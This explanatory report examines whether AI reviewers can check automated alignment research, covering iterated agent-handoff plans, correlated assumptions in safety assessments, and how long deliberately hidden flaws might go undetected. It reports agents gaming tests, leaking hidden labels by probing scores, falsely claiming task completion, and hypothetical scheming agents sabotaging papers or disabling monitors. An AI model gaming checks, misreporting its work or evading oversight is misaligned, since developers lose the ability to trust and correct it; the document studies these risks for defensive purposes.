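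- **Reviews by the same model before and after training.** Developers could train a model further on mathematics and code alone, then have experts rate how well each version weighs the faults in new papers. A clear improvement would be the most direct evidence that judgement carries over, because nothing else about the model would have changed.

NeurIPS's *AI reviewing experiment* will test whether AI assistance improves reviews. Some reviewers work without help, some can consult a language model freely, and others get more structured guidance on using one. Area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which group they came from. Better reviews from the assisted groups would strengthen the case for AI assistants, but people still write the reviews, so the results can't show whether a model could judge a paper alone.

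## Why does the order matter for automated alignment research?

Automating alignment research only works if someone can tell good research from bad. If AI systems become reliable reviewers early, they can do much of that checking. If they become productive researchers first, a developer could have thousands of reassuring results about a new model and no good way to know which to believe.

### The plan, step by step

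Leike called the first goal of this plan a minimum viable product for alignment, or alignment MVP. Carlsmith uses the term for AI systems that can safely do every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building an alignment MVP should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, an AI system that is far more capable than people and behaves as they intend. If people couldn't align a superintelligence unaided, they might still be able to build the MVP, which could then work on the harder problem much faster than they can.

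In the AXRP interview, Leike pictured people eventually doing 1% of the work or less, so that the same team could in principle do 100 times as much research. He acknowledged that nobody could look at all of it in detail, so he wants AI systems to help people evaluate it.

Bowkis and colleagues describe the plan as a series of agents, each more capable than the last. With AI reviewers included, one round goes like this:

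1. The developer establishes that the current agent, Agent N, isn't scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden goal.
2. Many copies of Agent N work with human researchers on how to align its successor, Agent N+1.
3. People and AI reviewers check the results.
4. They combine the evidence into an overall safety assessment of Agent N+1.
5. If scheming looks unlikely enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2.

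The hope is that each new agent will be only slightly more capable than the last, so that the last one can align it. But if each round's assessment had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, there would be a 23% chance of at least one error in five rounds. A single error could make the later assessments unreliable, because a scheming agent might then be helping to write them.

An alignment MVP doesn't have to replace people completely. Carlsmith suggests that people could let it do the research and step in only when they find a problem. This is safe only if they, or AI reviewers they trust, can find the problems.

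### Judging an output and judging the process behind it

Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating a piece of work from evaluating the process that produced it. A physicist deciding whether to trust a string theory textbook can work through its claims. Someone who knows no physics can instead consider the reputations of the professors who wrote it and how carefully other experts reviewed it.

Most real judgements mix the two. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a detective believes a suspect's alibi partly because the story is detailed and consistent, and partly because the suspect probably couldn't invent such a story. The same story from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence. A manager's code review may also catch honest mistakes but miss bugs a programmer has hidden on purpose. The review may still be good enough if the manager has other reasons to trust the programmer.

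AI reviewers that only read papers evaluate outputs, and they need to be better at evaluating them when there is little evidence that the producer is trying to get things right.

Researchers can gather such evidence about an AI system by studying how its behaviour carries over from tasks they can grade to tasks they can't. If they can grade physics problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train a model on difficulty 1 and test it on difficulty 2. The result gives some indication of how far they can trust it at difficulty 3. They can also look inside the model for signs of its goals.

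AI systems can also help evaluate outputs, for example by splitting a question into easier parts or debating it in front of a human judge. Carlsmith doubts that such methods would let ordinary online workers evaluate new research in string theory. But an alignment MVP only has to match top human experts, and he thinks research at that level is substantially easier to evaluate than superhuman research.

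### Four cases

The most important order here is meaning (c), which ability first becomes reliable enough to use without a human check. An invented example shows how much this order affects what the plan can do. Suppose a developer's agents write 400 alignment papers a month, and its human experts can review 20 of them thoroughly and without mistakes. Strong agents produce sound papers half the time, and weak agents 2% of the time. A reliable AI reviewer reads every paper and accepts 90% of the sound ones and 0.1% of the unsound ones. Without such a reviewer, the developer uses only papers that its experts have approved.

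| Case | Papers that are sound | Reviewer | Sound papers accepted per month | With twice the computing power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewer-first | 2% | AI | 7 | 14 |
| Producer-first | 50% | People | 10 | 10 |
| Both together | 50% | AI | 180 | 360 |
| Neither | 2% | People | 0.4 | 0.4 |

In the reviewer-first case, the developer has to generate 400 papers to get seven good ones, and accepts an unsound paper every two or three months. This is wasteful, but progress depends on computing power rather than the number of experts. The AI reviewer can also start checking human research immediately. The main danger is delay, because other AI systems may speed up capabilities research, where success is easier to measure. If the agents never find a way to align the next model, the developer at least knows they have failed.

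In the case where AI systems can produce research before they can review it, more computing power only adds to the backlog of unread papers, which grows by 380 a month. About half of these papers are sound, so the developer will be tempted to use them unread. It would be safer to give the agents problems where a program or an experiment can do most of the checking, and to have them spend more effort on making their work easy to review.

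If AI systems become able to produce and review research at the same time, the plan can run at full speed, provided the reviewer keeps up as the producer improves. If the agents' mistakes became subtler and the reviewer's false-accept rate rose from 0.1% to 10%, it would accept 20 unsound papers a month. Such a rise is more likely if one model does both jobs, because it can miss the same mistakes in both roles.

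If AI systems develop neither ability, people get one sound paper from the agents about every two and a half months. They can still write code and run experiments for human researchers. Carlsmith adds that even limited automated research could produce evidence of danger, which might persuade developers to slow down and give people more time.

The situation is worse if people can't recognise good alignment proposals either, even each other's. The discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment* considers trusting people who have had good ideas about other problems. That means judging the process instead of the output, and success on other problems might not carry over to alignment.

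A developer can be in different cases for different kinds of research. It may also be unable to tell the producer-first case from the one where AI has both abilities, because in both cases the papers look good and an AI reviewer might accept many of them. The reviewer is right to accept them only in the second case.

### How honest research could mislead

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could produce convincing safety assessments that are badly wrong, even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone. They worry that neither people nor AI systems will notice errors in the research, leading a developer to deploy a dangerous model in good faith. They set aside sabotage by a scheming agent and cases where the agents find no solution and everyone knows it.

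The argument depends on the fuzzy tasks that people judge badly, which they call hard to supervise. They identify three that are important in alignment research:

- **Measuring the right thing.** Researchers can't put a powerful AI system where it could do serious harm and see what happens. They rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on models deliberately trained to misbehave, and have to judge how much these reveal about the real system.
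- **Combining evidence.** An overall safety assessment draws on many results, and if one is wrong, others may be wrong for the same reason.
- **Steering the research.** Someone has to decide which directions are worth pursuing and whether the work covers enough of the possible dangers.

An agent that learns these tasks from human judgements will also learn the mistakes in them. Human researchers make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI research should be harder to spot:

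- **Training for approval.** If developers reward research that human judges approve of, agents learn to avoid the errors that judges notice. The remaining errors are mostly ones that judges miss.
- **Unfamiliar mistakes.** An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested. A human researcher is unlikely to do this, so a reviewer may not think to look for it.
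- **Shared origins.** Copies of one model have the same parameters and training data, so they are likely to make the same mistakes.
- **Volume.** Agents can produce far more research than people, which puts reviewers under pressure to work quickly and makes it harder to see how the results depend on each other.
- **Arguments beyond human understanding.** A method for aligning a superintelligence might rely on concepts that people can't follow.

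The first reason is the best supported, since experiments described earlier show producers learning to exploit a reviewer's weaknesses. The last reason is speculative. Bowkis and colleagues don't compare error rates in human and AI alignment research, so the size of the difference is unknown. They do cite current AI failures that don't involve scheming. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of attempts. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but this may change as the tasks get harder to check.

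The problem could spread further once agents choose their own measures of success. If an agent invents a flawed honesty score, every later study that tries to raise the score inherits the flaw. Later experiments eventually expose mistakes like this in most sciences, but in alignment research the first clear sign might be a deployed model that causes serious harm.

### Ten papers that share one assumption

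In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, Agent N writes ten papers, and each gives evidence that Agent N+1 isn't scheming. All ten assume that the persona selection model, one framework for explaining how AI agents behave, is correct. Anyone who treats the papers as independent evidence will be much too confident that Agent N+1 isn't scheming.

They give no figures, but invented ones can show how large the effect can be. Suppose scheming seems 50% likely before anyone reads the papers. Suppose also that, if the assumption is correct, an agent that isn't scheming is three times as likely to produce each paper's result as one that is. Ten independent results would then multiply the odds against scheming by 3^10, or 59,049, and leave a 0.0017% chance of scheming.

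Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the assumption is wrong, in which case the papers would have had the same results whether or not the agent was scheming. If *q* is the chance that the assumption is wrong, the papers multiply the odds against scheming by

1 / [*q* + (1 − *q*) / 3^10].

With *q* at 10%, this is almost exactly 10, so the chance of scheming is about 9%, more than 5,000 times the first estimate. Another hundred papers with the same assumption would hardly change that. If five of the ten papers instead relied on an unrelated assumption that also had a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance of scheming would fall to about 1.1%.

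A reviewer could check all ten papers perfectly and still miss the problem, because every experiment might be sound and every conclusion might follow from the assumption. A low false-accept rate on single papers is therefore not enough. Someone also has to work out how the papers depend on each other, which can be difficult because papers can look unrelated in pairs but depend on each other as a group. The dependence can also change suddenly. For example, if Agent N+1 learned to influence its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't would fail at once.

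An agent could choose a few key papers for people to study, but the assessment would then depend on the agent's judgement of which papers matter. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from safety engineering that maps which claims depend on which. They also propose having an agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies that people can check. A second agent would test how much the new studies preserve by trying to predict the original conclusions from them alone.

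### Starting with research that experiments can check

Carlsmith is more optimistic, because he thinks people can evaluate much of alignment research the way they evaluate biology or physics. He calls this part empirical alignment research. Researchers can run experiments on a model at computer speed and inspect its internals, which gives them much better access than neuroscientists have to the brain. They can also check mathematical arguments formally. He is more worried about conceptual research, such as identifying new threats or planning an overall strategy, where people can often rely only on thinking and arguing.

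Carlsmith proposes automating empirical alignment research first and using it to find better ways of evaluating conceptual alignment research. For example, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which kinds of AI assistance help people find them. Carlsmith admits that such experiments are harder to design for questions without an agreed answer.

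He accepts that a safety assessment is partly conceptual, but is cautiously optimistic that building an alignment MVP won't require major conceptual advances. He also expects companies to put a lot of effort into evaluation, because they need it to automate other valuable work. That effort may come too late if they automate capabilities research first.

Two studies from Anthropic's fellows programme support the first part of his proposal. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents a problem that mirrors people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A weak model labels examples, often wrongly, and the agents look for ways to train a stronger model on these labels so that it outperforms the weak one.

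The score, called "performance gap recovered", is 0 if the strong model does no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would after training on correct labels. For example, if the teacher gets 60% of the answers right and training on correct labels would give 80%, a method that reaches 75% scores 0.75. On a set of human preferences between chat replies, two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

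Checking was easy because the researchers already had the correct labels. They hid the labels from the agents and used a program to compare each submission with them. The agents still found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. One was to change the prediction for a single test example and see whether the score went up, which revealed the correct label.

The methods also didn't always work on other tasks or models. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best one scored 0.94 on mathematics but 0.47 on coding, and the second best made the coding results worse. When the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, they found no significant improvement.

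Anthropic suggests that running many cheap experiments could make up for a lack of research taste, and that evaluation could then become the main bottleneck. It acknowledges that the problem it chose is unusually well suited to automation. When people supervise a more capable system in practice, they won't have the correct labels needed to calculate this score.

### Ten failures with a score for each

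*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested agents on problems closer to a developer's everyday work. Teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten failures in small open models, usually one at a time. The failures included sycophancy, deception, power seeking, invented claims and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

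For each failure, the agents tried to improve the model's scores on three to five benchmarks. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved on each:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

The researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, which is zero if any of them is zero. A method that achieved 90% of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on a third would score 0, while one that achieved 50% on all three would score 0.5. The agents never saw the test questions. An automatic check rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The researchers also kept one further benchmark secret for each failure.

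The top method beat the untrained model on the secret benchmark for all ten failures. The methods chosen for further tests also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In open-ended conversations with an AI auditor, the trained models did better in almost every comparison.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas, which covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts.

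AI reviewers checked every proposal before the agents could test it. One looked for forbidden training data, and another compared the code with a written description of the method. Later monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly agents rerunning the same method to get a lucky score. The researchers reported none of these methods as successes. But the agents ran on the same model that reviewed suspected cheating, so the review may have missed some cases.

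The benchmarks were also incomplete. All ten reported methods lowered scores for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The automatic check passed the methods because its tests were too small to confirm a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points.

In an early test closer to the plan itself, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training.

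Both studies are good evidence that AI agents can do useful alignment research when people have already chosen a good measure of success. They are much weaker evidence about the kind of reviewing that Bowkis and colleagues worry about, because both used fixed scores to determine which methods had worked. Chen and colleagues chose their task partly because it could be scored this way, and they warn that the results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise.

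### Claims that are unsafe to verify

Even good reviewers may struggle with alignment claims that are unsafe to verify. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, attributes this to a trade-off in which more direct feedback tends to be less safe to get. For example, testing a drug on cells in a dish is safe but may reveal little about how it affects patients. Giving it to patients reveals much more, but a patient may die before the test shows that the drug fails.

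In capabilities research, the trade-off between direct feedback and risk is often manageable. A developer who wants an AI system to make money can first let it trade with virtual money, then with real money, and finally let it run a company. Each step gives more direct feedback at greater risk, but most mistakes only cost money. There may be no such series of steps for testing claims about how a superintelligence will behave.

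This is a problem for AI reviewers as well as producers. To measure a reviewer's false-accept rate, developers need research they know to be flawed (about 1,200 papers in an earlier example). They can't collect such a set for claims about superintelligence if nobody can safely find out which of those claims are false. A reviewer might be reliable on these claims, but developers would have to infer this from its record on other research.

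Researchers may never face such a large leap. A commenter on the note argued that AI progress has been rapid but continuous, with smaller gaps between models as companies release them more often. If that continues, tests on one model should be a good guide to the next. This is a central disagreement in the note, along with how much today's experiments reveal about superhuman systems. Small steps would help, but a small gain in ability might still give a model an option that earlier ones never had, such as switching off the software that monitors it.

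The commenter also pointed out that people struggle with alignment research when they can't measure success. But automation could make the consequences worse if it speeds up capabilities research but not alignment research.

Carlsmith argues that developers can use an alignment MVP before they can verify claims about superintelligence, because the MVP only needs to work at the level of top human experts. Experts can test it on problems they can grade and watch how its behaviour changes as the problems get harder. This makes the early rounds of the plan more plausible, but it is less reassuring for later rounds, when the agents are far more capable than anyone who could grade them.

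The argument is therefore weakest for narrow claims, such as whether a training method reduces sycophancy in a current model, and strongest for overall assessments of much more capable models.

### The reviewing skills that the plan needs most

Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, predicted in March that AI would do nearly all clearly specified technical alignment work within 6 to 12 months. Africa expected that, for at least 18 months, AI would be unable to replace human judgement about whether a precise definition captures the original concern. The last tasks to be automated would probably be judging research directions and weighing evidence about whether to trust a model. These are one researcher's estimates, and Africa says there is little quantitative evidence on the skill of making vague concerns precise.

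If the estimates are right, AI reviewers will be slowest to acquire the skills that the plan needs most:

- **Judging whether a test measures the right thing.** A reviewer has to notice, for example, that a supposed honesty test only measures whether a model knows the facts. Otherwise agents could raise the score indefinitely without making the model more honest.
- **Finding shared assumptions and weighing evidence.** This is the skill that the ten papers require. It would be less demanding if developers could base a safety assessment on a few independent lines of evidence, as Carlsmith hopes.
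- **Noticing what is missing.** An assessment may leave out a danger that nobody tested for, and a report that nothing is missing is hard to confirm.

Checking details is still useful, because an AI reviewer that compares code with its description or looks for leaked test answers can catch many ordinary errors and leave people more time for judgement. But the tests described earlier mostly cover one paper or proof at a time, so a reviewer could do well on them and still combine ten sound papers into a badly overconfident assessment.

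Bowkis and colleagues suggest several ways to measure the missing skills. Researchers could test how well agents predict sets of related events, which requires accounting for shared causes. They could also test whether AI help lets non-experts correctly judge answers to questions that only experts can answer. In another test, one team would have an agent hide errors across a collection of papers, and a second team would try to find them with AI help.

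## How long could deceptive research assistance go unnoticed?

An AI system that helps with research could deliberately hide a flaw, for example to make a safety method look better than it is. How long the flaw goes unnoticed depends on when people get a reviewer that can expose it, and therefore on whether AI systems learn to review research before they learn to produce it.

### The period at risk

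The period at risk begins when an AI system can produce research with hidden flaws that every review available at the time would miss. It ends when a reviewer that people have good reason to trust can expose those flaws. If the period began in January 2028 and ended in July 2029, a flawed paper from March 2028 would go undetected for 16 months, or longer if nobody thought to run the new reviewer on old papers.

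If AI systems become good at producing research before they become good at reviewing it, deceptive assistance could go unnoticed once the flaws in their research are too subtle for human experts to catch. This would last until AI reviewers could detect those flaws.

If reliable AI reviewers come first, there may never be a period when deceptive research assistance goes unnoticed. But a reviewer with a hidden goal could deliberately pass flawed papers. A reviewer could also miss the flaws because it has the same blind spots as the producer, a particular risk when both belong to one model family. In either case there is such a period anyway, and the developer is less likely to suspect it because an AI reviewer has approved everything.

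Nobody can tell when deceptive research assistance starts to go unnoticed, because research with undetectable flaws looks like research without any. Developers can plant flaws and count how many get past reviewers, but a capable deceiver might choose flaws that are harder to find. Even after reviewers learn to catch one AI system's flaws, a more capable system can introduce new ones that they miss.

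### Finding a flaw and proving deceit

A reviewer can often show that a result is wrong without knowing whether the error was deliberate. If an experiment lacks a control condition, the paper looks the same whether the agent forgot the control or deliberately left it out to get a particular answer. Someone deciding whether to rely on the result only needs to know about the flaw.

Whether a flaw is an honest mistake or sabotage affects how the rest of the producer's work should be checked. Honest mistakes can turn up anywhere, so a random sample of papers gives a fair idea of how many remain. But a deceptive producer can put flaws where they do the most damage. If an agent has written 10,000 papers and sabotaged five, an audit of 100 random papers has only about a 5% chance of including any of them. In that case, the developer would do better to audit the papers that its decision depends on.

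Carlsmith points out that missing sabotage is also worse than missing an ordinary error, because sabotage is meant to defeat safety efforts. However, he thought it quite unlikely that the models of 2025 were scheming.

A safety decision therefore depends first on finding flaws. Proof of deceit would help a developer decide whether to keep using the agent, but it may take too long to get. The developer can instead treat any serious, unexplained flaw in an important result as a reason to re-check everything else the same model has done. If the flaw was an honest mistake, the re-check wastes some computing power and time.

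### A simple model of the backlog

Suppose research output doubles every *d* months, and each piece of research gets a reliable review *L* months after it appears. The total amount of research at time *t* is then proportional to 2^(*t*/*d*). The reviewed part is everything that existed *L* months ago, which is proportional to 2^((*t* − *L*)/*d*). Dividing the second amount by the first gives the reviewed share, 2^(−*L*/*d*), so the share of all output not yet reliably reviewed is

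1 − 2^(−*L*/*d*).

If output doubles every four months and review lags by six months, that share is about 65%. These numbers are illustrative, and the table shows how much the result depends on them.

| Output doubles every | Review lags by 1 month | Review lags by 6 months | Review lags by 24 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months | 16% | 65% | 98% |
| 12 months | 6% | 29% | 75% |
| 22 months | 3% | 17% | 53% |

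The last row matches the growth of one field of human research. *To Err Is Human* reports that submissions to the ICLR conference rose from 1,013 in 2018 to 19,619 in 2026, which means they doubled about every 22 months. AI agents could increase output much faster, but probably not for long. Doubling every four months would mean growing 512-fold in three years, and the experiments would need much more computing power.

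The assumption of a constant lag is also doubtful. If a fixed number of people review the research, the lag grows as output grows. If everyone is instead waiting for a good enough AI reviewer, the lag could end suddenly, because AI systems can read thousands of papers in a day. Until then, *L* is the time since the period at risk began, and the unreviewed share rises every month.

The formula also gives every paper equal weight, but a developer whose safety case depends on 20 papers could have experts check only those 20. Nor is an unreviewed paper necessarily flawed. If 2% of papers had a serious hidden flaw and 65% were unreviewed, about 1.3% of all papers would contain a flaw that nobody had yet had a chance to find. The formula is most useful for showing how short the review lag has to be when output grows fast. To keep the unreviewed share below 10% with a four-month doubling time, reliable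 review would have to follow within about 18 days.

### How long human science takes

Retractions give a rough baseline for how long detection takes, because journals record the dates of publication and retraction. Steen, Casadevall and Fang (2013), in *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?*, examined 2,047 retracted articles in PubMed, a database of mostly biomedical research, and found that retraction came an average of 33 months after publication. They estimated that journals retract about half of the articles that need it within 20 months, and 83% within five years.

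Fraud usually goes uncorrected for longer than error, but not in every field. The table compares Steen and colleagues' findings with those of three single-field studies: *Retractions in Rheumatology*, *Comprehensive analysis of retracted journal articles in the field of veterinary medicine* and *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024*.

| Field | Time to retraction for error | Time to retraction for misconduct | Type of average |
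| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biomedicine | 26 months | 47 months | Mean |
| Rheumatology | 13 months | 18 months | Median |
| Veterinary medicine | 9 months | 30 months | Median |
| Nursing | 28 months | 17 months | Mean |

Nursing is the exception because of mass retractions in 2023. Of the 271 nursing papers that journals retracted that year, 222 were published in 2022. When a publisher discovers a batch of bad papers at once, it can retract them soon after publication, even in cases of misconduct.

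Retraction lags differ even more between publishers than between fields. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) analysed 46,087 retractions and found a median lag of 41 days at the engineering publisher IEEE and 1,568 days, or more than four years, at PLoS. Some of this difference reflects what each publisher was looking for. PLoS retracted papers for a wide mix of problems with data, images and conclusions. Nearly all of IEEE's retractions were of conference papers, and most of its notices gave little or no explanation.

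It isn't clear that science is getting faster at retracting papers. Steen and colleagues found an average lag between publication and retraction of 50 months for retracted articles published up to 2002 and 24 months for later ones, but the later average excludes any slow retractions that hadn't happened yet. In rheumatology the lag hardly changed between 2000 and 2023.

All these figures leave out flaws that nobody ever found, so they are a poor guide to the total risk. Steen and colleagues calculate that journals retracted about one article in 24,000 for fraud between 1973 and 2011. They also cite a meta-analysis of surveys which concluded that 2% of scientists had committed research fraud at least once. A share of scientists isn't comparable with a share of articles, but the difference is so large that most fraud has probably gone undetected.

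### What brings fraud to light

Peer review and replication seem to expose only a minority of frauds. *Scientific Misconduct and the Myth of Self-Correction in Science* (2012) analysed a set of known cases and found that most came to light through whistleblowers with inside information. The cases were a convenience sample, so the share may not hold for fraud in general. Fake papers can also get through review without unusual difficulty. *Metadata analysis of retracted fake papers in Naunyn-Schmiedeberg’s Archives of Pharmacology* found no clear difference between how long the journal took to publish fake papers and how long it took to publish others. The fakes then went unrecognised for one to six years.

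Deception in AI research may be harder to catch because an agent that works with copies of itself has no human colleague who might notice something odd and report it. But developers have some advantages over a university investigating a professor. They can keep every log, rerun the code and question another copy of the model. The logs could take the place of a whistleblower if someone reads them and the agent can't alter them.

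Outsiders can sometimes detect fraud from published results alone, as they did with the anaesthetist Yoshitaka Fujii. In 2000, other researchers noticed that the side effects reported in his drug trials varied far too little. A later analysis of 168 of his trials found that the distribution of patients' ages in one large study had a probability of less than 1 in 10^33 of arising by chance. But his papers were not retracted until more than a decade after the first suspicion.

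Investigators seem to find old frauds mainly when they already have a reason, such as another proven fraud, to recheck everything an author wrote. Steen and colleagues found that among fraudulent articles that took at least five years to retract, only 10% came from authors with a single retraction. This supports rechecking all of an AI model's work after finding one serious flaw, especially since copies of the model may have contributed to thousands of papers.

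Time to retraction also includes the time that journals take to act. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* (Shivantha, Au and colleagues, 2025) tracks 891 suspect papers that the team reported to editors and publishers. Only 30% had received a decision by April 2024. The estimated median wait was 38 months, and 13% of cases reached a decision within a year. When journals did decide, 86% of the outcomes were retractions or formal expressions of concern, so most of the resolved complaints were justified. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* cites a 2023 study of more than 17,000 publications reported on PubPeer, a website for criticising published papers, which found that only 21.5% were corrected.

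An AI developer that controls its own research can stop using a result without a journal's permission, so retraction delays probably overstate, perhaps by a lot, how long it would take to act on a known flaw. They are less useful for estimating how long it would take to find a flaw that someone had hidden well.

### Re-checking old research with newer models

A stronger model can recheck papers that earlier reviewers passed. *To Err Is Human* did this for 2,500 papers published between 2018 and 2025, using a checker in which one GPT-5 reviewer looked for mistakes and a second tried to remove false alarms. The checker reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99% of the papers. It marked at least one mistake as potentially substantive (one that might affect the results or mislead a reader) in 24% of the ICLR papers, 31% of the NeurIPS papers and 36% of the TMLR papers.

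The researchers examined 316 of these reports by hand and confirmed 263, or 83%. A 2018 paper, for example, said that a dataset contained 30 million pairs of examples, and the checker correctly put the number at about 0.3 million. It had no search tool, so it must have learned the correct size in training. The mistake had been in the literature for about seven years.

The researchers planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them on average. If each new generation of reviewers caught 60% of the remaining errors, three generations would catch 94%. But this assumes that each generation is as likely to catch the errors that earlier ones missed as any others. If models keep missing the same kinds of errors, a tenth generation may find few errors that the third didn't.

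The audit also covered only objective mistakes, such as faulty formulas and numbers that don't agree. It did not assess whether the experiments were well designed or whether the mistakes were deliberate. A deceptive agent would probably avoid arithmetic slips and instead choose a test that measures the wrong thing, which a later reviewer may find much harder to expose. So there is good evidence that newer models can find ordinary errors in old papers, but only weak evidence that they can find well-hidden sabotage.

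Re-checking also works better if developers plan for it. A finished paper may not contain enough information to expose a fabricated result, so developers would need to keep the code, data, logs and original models. They would also need a later reviewer whose trustworthiness doesn't depend on the research it is checking. If an early agent's deceptive research helped to train or approve the reviewer, the reviewer may be unreliable on the same points as the research.

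### When detection comes too late

Steen and colleagues observe that research fraud should ultimately be futile if science corrects itself. That may deter a scientist who wants a lasting reputation, but it would not deter an AI system that only needed its result to stand until a developer acted on it.

Doctors may treat patients on the basis of an unreliable result before anyone withdraws it, and a later correction can't undo that treatment. Shivantha and colleagues describe a guideline on the foetal pillow, a device used in Caesarean sections. The guideline changed after the trial that dominated the evidence was retracted, five years after the first concerns. They also cite a check of 374 trials in 18 systematic reviews about pregnancy and childbirth. A quarter of the trials were too untrustworthy to include, and leaving them out made an important difference to the conclusions or implications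 of six reviews.

A developer is in a similar position after it deploys a model. It can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but it can't reverse harm the model has already done. If it has published the model's parameters, it can't recall the copies other people have.

Research also continues while the deception goes unnoticed. Suppose a developer deploys a new agent in month 2 because of a sabotaged paper, and a reviewer that can expose the sabotage becomes available in month 6. If output doubles every four months, half of all the research that exists by then is newer than the deployment. The new agent may have written much of it, including work used to assess the reviewer. After finding the original flaw, the developer would still have to work out which later results depended on it.

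Waiting would avoid this, but the developer can't know in month 2 that a better reviewer is four months away. It can still base its decisions on how well it can currently review research. It might use unreviewed research to choose the next experiment, or to try a model on a small scale under close monitoring, since it can reverse both decisions if a flaw turns up. For a decision it can't reverse, it would need results in which current reviewers could have detected an error, even if the agent had been trying to deceive them.
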